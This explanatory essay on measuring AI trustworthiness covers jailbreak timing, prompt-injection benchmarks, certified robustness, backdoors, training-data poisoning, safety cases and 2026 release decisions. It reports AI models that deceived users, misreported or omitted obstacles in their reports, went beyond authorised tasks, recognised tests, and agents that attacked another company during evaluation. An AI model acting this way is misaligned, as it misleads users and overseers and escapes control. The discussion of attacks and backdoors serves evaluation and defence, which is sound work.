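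The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier seven-hour test concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker.

Safeguards also vary in strength between companies and kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says that some companies' latest models might take 30 minutes to defeat and others five hours. A model that looks very robust in its developer's report may take much less time to defeat on requests that the developer made less effort to block, and a single number of hours for the whole model would hide this difference.

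The 40-fold difference is also uncertain because it comes from only one test of each system. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find an attack in any given minute, however long they have already searched. Two equally strong systems would then show a gap of at least 42 times (seven hours against ten minutes) in 2/43, or about 5%, of such comparisons. AISI's account of the two attacks adds to the evidence for a real difference, but repeated tests by separate teams would be better evidence.

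AISI adds that a model's compliance with harmful requests is not the same as risk, since its answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

Hours of expert work may become a poorer guide to security as attackers automate. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. OpenAI says its automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. That total measures the company's effort but not how long an attacker would need. The computing time before each success would be a more useful marker, along with what the attacker was allowed to see.

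AISI also found that, across models in a public attack competition, scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). By the standard that *Safetywashing* applied to safety benchmarks, this is good discriminant evidence that robustness is not just a by-product of capability, so a buyer can't assume the most capable model will be the hardest to attack.

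### Instructions hidden in an agent's reading

An attacker may be able to manipulate the assistant without talking to it. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. If the retailer's assistant reads product reviews, anyone who can post a review can try to give it instructions.

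A test that measured only resistance would give a perfect score to an agent that refused to read anything. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore measures usefulness as well. It gives agents 97 realistic tasks in settings such as banking and travel, with working tools, and pairs them with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. It reports three figures:

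- **Benign utility** is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose the retailer tests two defences. The first reduces the attack success rate from 20% to 2%, but also reduces benign utility from 80% to 45% because it treats ordinary complaints as attacks. The second reduces the attack success rate to 5% and leaves benign utility at 78%. The first defence looks better on attack success rate alone, but it leaves the assistant completing about 44% fewer tasks than before.

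When AgentDojo launched, leading models completed fewer than two-thirds of its tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded less than a quarter of the time against the best agents, and about 8% of the time after the researchers added a detector for injected instructions. Those models are now old, and their scores have dated more than the benchmark's design, partly because researchers can add new attacks. New attacks are necessary because a defence that does well against a fixed set can fail against an attacker who has studied the defence.

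Recent models resist injected instructions much better than earlier ones on their developers' own tests. OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 96.23% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% in Astra, which means the share of successful attacks fell about 18-fold, to 0.21%. But an agent may read a lot of hostile text. If each of 1,000 injected instructions had an independent 0.21% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. It therefore still matters what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. The retailer could limit the damage by requiring an employee to approve any refund above £50.

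### A marker with a proof

All of these rates depend on which attacks the testers tried. With randomized smoothing, testers can instead prove that no attack within a stated limit will change a classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard version.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of returned goods into "damaged" and "undamaged". Instead of classifying a photograph once, the retailer makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value in each, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier will give the same answer for any altered photograph that is less than a distance R from the original:

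R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance d, the cloud around it moves by d too. Most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, the leading answer's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two probabilities become equal when d = R.

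With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by up to 0.64 without changing the answer. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only 0.0017 within this radius, which is less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

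Testers have to estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence. If all of 1,000 copies gave the same answer, the 3/n bound would put pA at 0.997 or more, and the certified radius would be about 1.37. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the photographs harder to classify. A wrong answer can also be certified, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images.

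This guarantee transfers poorly to open-ended language. Small changes to a photograph rarely alter what it shows, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. So no simple measure of distance separates the changes that should matter from those that shouldn't. An attacker who can write anything also has no reason to stay close to an existing prompt. Finally, smoothing needs a small set of possible answers to count votes for, but a chatbot can word a forbidden answer in countless ways.

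Researchers have proved narrower guarantees for language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a filter checks a prompt and shortened versions of it, and the prompt is blocked if the filter flags any of them. If the filter would flag a harmful request without any added text, an attacker can't hide the request by adding text to the end, up to a fixed length. The guarantee covers only requests the filter already recognises, and the extra checks make false alarms more likely.

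### Tampering with the weights

An attacker with access to the weights can bypass most of these defences, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, that users can switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer hosts. A useful marker is how much further training it takes to undo a safeguard. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but might not survive fine-tuning, which tests on the original weights alone would not have shown.

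Tampering can also add a behaviour. A backdoor makes a model behave normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, the retailer's assistant might approve any refund when a message contains a particular phrase that ordinary testing would almost certainly never include.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA, tested methods for finding backdoors. NIST, which ran the tests, gave research teams a set of models labelled as clean or backdoored so that they could develop detectors. It then ran the detectors on models that the teams had never seen. A detector had to state the probability p that each model contained a backdoor, and one of the scores was:

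loss = −ln(p) for a backdoored model, and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one

A detector that always answered 50% would have an average loss of 0.69. One that gave the wrong answer a 99% probability would have a loss of 4.6 on that model, so false confidence was heavily penalised. Keeping the models hidden was a strength of the design, because teams could not tune their detectors to the answers. But the organisers had planted all the backdoors, so detectors could learn to recognise their methods, and a real attacker might use a different one. Many of the models were also small classifiers, which are very different from chatbots.

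*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested a linear probe on language models that the researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe, built from generic questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, detected with an AUROC above 0.99 when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the signal might result from how they had planted the backdoors. Unlike TrojAI's methods, the probe can raise an alarm when a trigger appears in use, but a buyer can't use it to check beforehand whether the model has a trigger that nobody has tried.

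### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. They assume that the attacker trains the model and hands it over, as an outside contractor might.

One of their theorems covers a tester who can submit any input and see the output. The trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but a built-in check can recognise. To find an input on which the backdoored model differs from an honest one, the tester would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, the work this takes grows impossibly fast as the secret key gets longer. A better choice of test accounts would have exposed the retailer's assistant B, but no method of choosing inputs gives this tester a realistic chance of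 finding the right one.

A tester with the weights might notice the signature check. Another theorem shows that even full access to the weights and training data may not be enough to detect tampering, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. In these models, part of the network keeps its initial random values, and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker secretly chooses those initial values from a distribution that looks random. Distinguishing them from truly random values would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

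Neither theorem shows that real models contain such backdoors, and the result about complete access doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) builds backdoors into the type of network that language models use. It argues that defenders who have the weights still could not find an input that triggers them, though they might notice something odd in the network.

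The theorems are also about finding a backdoor, which may not be necessary to disable it. Some of the same researchers later showed how to remove backdoors without detecting them, though only for certain simple kinds of function. For a buyer, a clean backdoor scan can't make up for not knowing who trained the model.

### Signatures and training records

Integrity markers show whether a copy of a model has been altered. A developer can compute a short fingerprint from the model's weights and sign it with a secret key. A retailer of the model then computes the fingerprint of its own copy and checks it against the signed one. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so a match shows that the retailer has the same weights the developer signed.

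The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a broader check called attestation, which is evidence that a system is running an approved configuration of hardware, software, agent components and weights. The government asks companies and researchers how to make such checks practical at scale, and lists verifying that a system runs "exactly the weights that have been approved" as a research topic, so it was still treating this as unfinished work for large AI systems.

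A signature can connect other markers to the model in use. The retailer's 1.5% rate of false claims applies to the weights its testers examined, and a matching fingerprint shows that customers are talking to a model with those weights. Attestation could also reveal whether somebody had changed the assistant's tools or instructions since the test. However, a valid signature provides no evidence that the model behaves well. If a developer signed assistant B, which lies to customers with a purchase history, the signature would still verify. A failed check doesn't show bad behaviour either, since harmless fine-tuning also changes the fingerprint.

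Training records cover the data and code that produced the weights. They can help an investigator trace a flaw, as AuditBench's developers did when they found users' messages among the correct replies in their training data. But listing a data source doesn't show that its contents are safe. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that poisoning a model's training data may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in each model they tested, regardless of its size. If 250 such documents were hidden among 100 million, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them.

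## From separate markers to a decision to deploy

Even with a rate of false refund claims, a probe, an attack success rate and a signed fingerprint, the retailer would still have to decide whether to deploy its assistant. It could combine the markers into a single score, require each to meet a threshold, or write an argument, stating what each marker is supposed to prove.

### Weighted scores

Confiance.ai, a French research programme that includes engineers from companies such as Thales and Valeo, has worked on single scores. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree, from broad ones down to ones that somebody can measure. They convert each measurement to a scale from 0, where the property is absent, to 1, where the system fully satisfies the criterion. The most common way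 to combine the results is a weighted sum:

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u is a converted measurement and each w is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The table uses invented figures to compare two versions of the retailer's assistant.

| Marker | Weight | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about company policy | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| True statements about refunds | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
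| Resistance to instructions hidden in reviews | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Weighted score | | 0.896 | 0.885 |

The first version gets the higher score even though it obeys 90% of the instructions that strangers hide in product reviews. The retailer could give resistance more weight, but a total failure on one marker can't lower the score by more than that marker's weight. If the pass mark is 0.8, an otherwise perfect assistant that completely fails one marker will fall below the pass mark only if that marker's weight is above 0.2. At most four markers can have weights that high, because the weights add up to 1.

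A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria are independent, which Mattioli and colleagues call a major limitation. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every combination of markers. The retailer might decide that good policy answers and true refund statements are together worth only 0.3 without resistance to attack, instead of 0.9. The calculation credits the lowest score in full, then multiplies each further rise by the weight of the markers that reach it. If true refund statements alone are worth 0.2, the first version gets:

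0.10 × 1 + (0.98 − 0.10) × 0.3 + (0.99 − 0.98) × 0.2 ≈ 0.37

The second version could keep its 0.885. But with ten markers the retailer would have to choose 1,022 weights, and someone could dispute any of them. Mattioli and colleagues described this step of their method as a work in progress.

### Minimum thresholds

Thresholds are simpler. If the retailer required 95% resistance to hidden instructions, the first version would fail however well it did on everything else.

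OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. High capability is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability is enough to create new ones. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A model that crosses a threshold can therefore still be released if its safeguards are sufficient. According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with High capability in AI self-improvement.

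Each added threshold gives a sound model another chance to fail. If a sound model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten. Developers will be tempted to rerun failed tests until the model passes, which also gives unsound models more chances to pass.

### Markers that share a mistake

Passing two tests is less reassuring if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 90% of honest assistants and 20% of dishonest ones pass a test. If an assistant is initially as likely to be dishonest as honest, a pass lowers the chance that it is dishonest from 50% to 18%. If a second test has the same pass rates and errs independently, passing both lowers the chance to 5%.

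Now suppose one language model grades both tests, and a dishonest assistant that passes one usually passes the other. If 16% of dishonest assistants pass both tests instead of 4%, passing both lowers the chance of dishonesty only to about 16%. A weaker second test that passed half of all dishonest assistants, but whose errors were independent of the first test's, would lower it to 11%. So a less accurate marker can be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors have a different cause.

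*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* concludes that some of the verdicts from Anthropic's alignment tests are more confident than the methods justify. Many of the evaluators belonged to the same model family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. The review does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, so it shows which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for developers of the most advanced models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover companies that build on somebody else's model, but the retailer could use the same format.

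Its main claim might be that, over the next three months, the assistant will mislead at most 100 customers a month about refunds and will not lie to them about anything else. Four supporting claims would each need evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| False refund claims are rare | Behavioural marker: none in 1,200 staged statements, so at most 0.25%, or 100 a month | Real customers differ from staged ones, or the assistant can tell them apart |
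| Software blocks most of the false claims that remain | It caught 190 of 200 false claims that testers inserted | The assistant words a claim in a way that the software does not recognise |
| The assistant does not lie about things no log records, such as warranty terms | Internal marker: staff find no lies among the replies that a probe flags | The probe misses the kind of lie this assistant tells |
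| The tests describe the assistant that customers use | Fingerprints of the weights, instructions and tools all match | Somebody changes one of these without repeating the tests |

Together, the first two claims imply that at most about five false claims a month should get through, because the software catches 95% of at most 100. But the test and the software use the same matching rule, which ignores "your refund should be with you soon". If the assistant started writing that to customers whose refunds had failed, the test and the software would both miss it, and both claims would fail. The retailer could guard against this by having employees compare a random sample of conversations with the refund log.

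The third claim is the weakest, since Cooney and colleagues found that probes did little better than chance at detecting lies a model had been trained to tell. Suppose the retailer trains a copy of its assistant to lie about warranties, and the probe catches 70% of the copy's lies. If the real assistant told 40 such lies a month and the probe had an independent 70% chance of catching each, staff would almost certainly see some of them. If the probe could not detect this assistant's way of lying, they might see none. The retailer can't tell from the 70% figure which of these situations it is in.

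The probe's evidence also comes from live replies, so it can't support a decision made before launch. The retailer could start with a small trial, or narrow the main claim by having the assistant pass all warranty questions to employees.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example of this type of argument. Its first claim is that dangerous misalignment was unlikely from the start, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. The second is that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. If the third claim is false, the second loses much of its support. Models are becoming more reliable on complex tasks, so Anthropic will need a different reason to believe the third claim about later models.

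### Safety cases for training

A model can cause harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. In September, OpenAI proposed making safety cases for training runs as well. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in the proposal, which Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

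The proposal covers measurements and procedures. For alignment, it lists offline tests, backtesting, worst-case stress tests, and tracking how often models game or recognise evaluations. Before a run, staff would write down how it could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. OpenAI would also need to be able to pause and roll back the run, and would investigate the causes of any incident.

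Zvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. A company could check off a stress test without stating what the result proves or which result would stop the run. Zvi also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would make the count a better marker of the model's behaviour, because a stronger sandbox would reduce the number of successful attempts even if the model tried just as often.

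OpenAI already uses an internal marker to decide when to intervene in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the likely violation is critical and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. Because a high reading triggers an investigation rather than a verdict, OpenAI can tolerate more false alarms than if the classifier decided alone.

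In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. An alignment score may therefore justify more training in a sandbox but not a release.

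### Two decisions in 2026

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July, it relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties.

This argument works only if the judgement about Fable 5 was right and the tests would have revealed any new problem in Opus 5. The second condition is doubtful because Opus 5 could tell real deployment data from an imitation 95% of the time, so it might have behaved differently in tests. Errors can also accumulate if each new model is judged by comparison with the last, and Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5.5, by the end of September. For example, if each of five comparisons had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all five were sound would be only 77%.

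OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, a month before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports two reasons from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, which is also the retailer's main worry. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

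The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable product for safety, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users anyway. The decision also can't show whether the tests were right, since nobody will see how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with the public.

Outsiders could check much less of this decision than of the decisions to release other models:

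| Model | Decision | What the developer disclosed | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Released | A system card with test results | AISI tested for sabotage |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released | A system card with alignment and monitorability results | AISI and Apollo Research tested alignment, and AISI also tested monitorability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Two regressions, described to the press without scores | None mentioned in the press accounts |

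Markers are harder to validate if developers publish detailed results only for models that pass, because outsiders can't compare them with the results of models that fail. Judging an entrance exam only by the marks of admitted students would pose the same problem.

OpenAI reported that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. Similar behaviour was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", but without matching figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model was more honest or OpenAI had lowered its standard. Zvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests.

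Outside reviewers can do more when a developer gives them access. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* on Claude Opus 4, the evaluation organisation METR read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and commented on whether the removals were justified. This access lets a reviewer check the reasoning, but checking the measurements would require running tests. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October 2026. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier, after adding safeguards.

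### Standards and audits

Common standards would make it harder for a developer to change its tests or its pass mark between releases. But AI has no equivalent of a reference kilogram. Mattioli and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, measurement means comparing a quantity with a reference of the same kind, so nobody can measure trustworthiness itself. A shared set of model organisms might partly serve as a reference by letting laboratories test their detectors on the same known flaws.

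The Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research, includes metrology, the science of measurement, among its priorities. The UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), has a Centre for AI Measurement. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* sets out five principles from a report NPL published in March 2026. They include judging a system by its intended purpose and the consequences of failure, and continuing to check it after adoption. These principles are for choosing measurements, so a tester would still have to decide what to count and what limit to set.

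Existing standards often concern how a company manages risk. ISO 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. OpenAI cites it in a framework that relates the company's practices to California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. A developer could meet the standard's requirements and still use an honesty test that measures the wrong thing.

OpenAI wants international standards to supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies know the models best, but they would help write the tests their own products must pass.

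In the United States, OpenAI has called for mandatory evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. According to a summary quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The plan also calls for a federal framework similar to SB 315, an Illinois law with audit requirements, and it would override state laws on the same risks.

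How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor is able to examine. An auditor of the retailer could confirm that its testers staged 2,000 conversations, found 18 false refund claims and reported them correctly. But the staged customers might still have been nothing like real ones, and to check that, the auditor would need access to live conversations and the refund log.

### Measuring outcomes or measuring models

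One of NPL's principles is to shift from measuring models to measuring their real-world effects, because people experience the whole system. If an employee must approve every refund above £50, an easily tricked assistant may lose the retailer less money than a more robust one with no refund limit. Counting the customers left expecting a refund that never comes would measure the combined effect of the model, its tools and its safeguards.

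Some decisions, however, must be made before outcomes are known. A developer deciding whether to continue a training run has no customers whose outcomes it could count. Developers also supply one model to many companies and can't foresee what safeguards those companies will use.

OpenAI has therefore proposed industry-wide limits based on the models themselves. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would give priority to monitorability. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

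perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln P(tᵢ)]

N is the number of tokens in the text, and P(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but companies split text into tokens differently, which affects perplexity. If one model splits a passage into 20 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If another splits the same passage into 10 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, its perplexity is 16. Both models gave the whole passage the same probability, about one in a trillion, so they predicted it equally well.

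Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this example, but other problems would remain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published perplexity values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

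Whether to judge a system mainly by its outcomes or by markers of the model depends largely on how common and how serious the failure is. False refund claims are frequent and the retailer can correct them, so it should judge its assistant mainly by outcomes. It can also use those outcomes to check whether its markers predict anything. A developer concerned about an attack on outside software has to rely more on markers of the model, even though it has fewer outcomes to check them against.

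The retailer and its supplier would also notice different problems. If the supplier made the model less honest, the refund log would show it only after customers had been misled. None of the supplier's measurements would change if the retailer removed its £50 limit.
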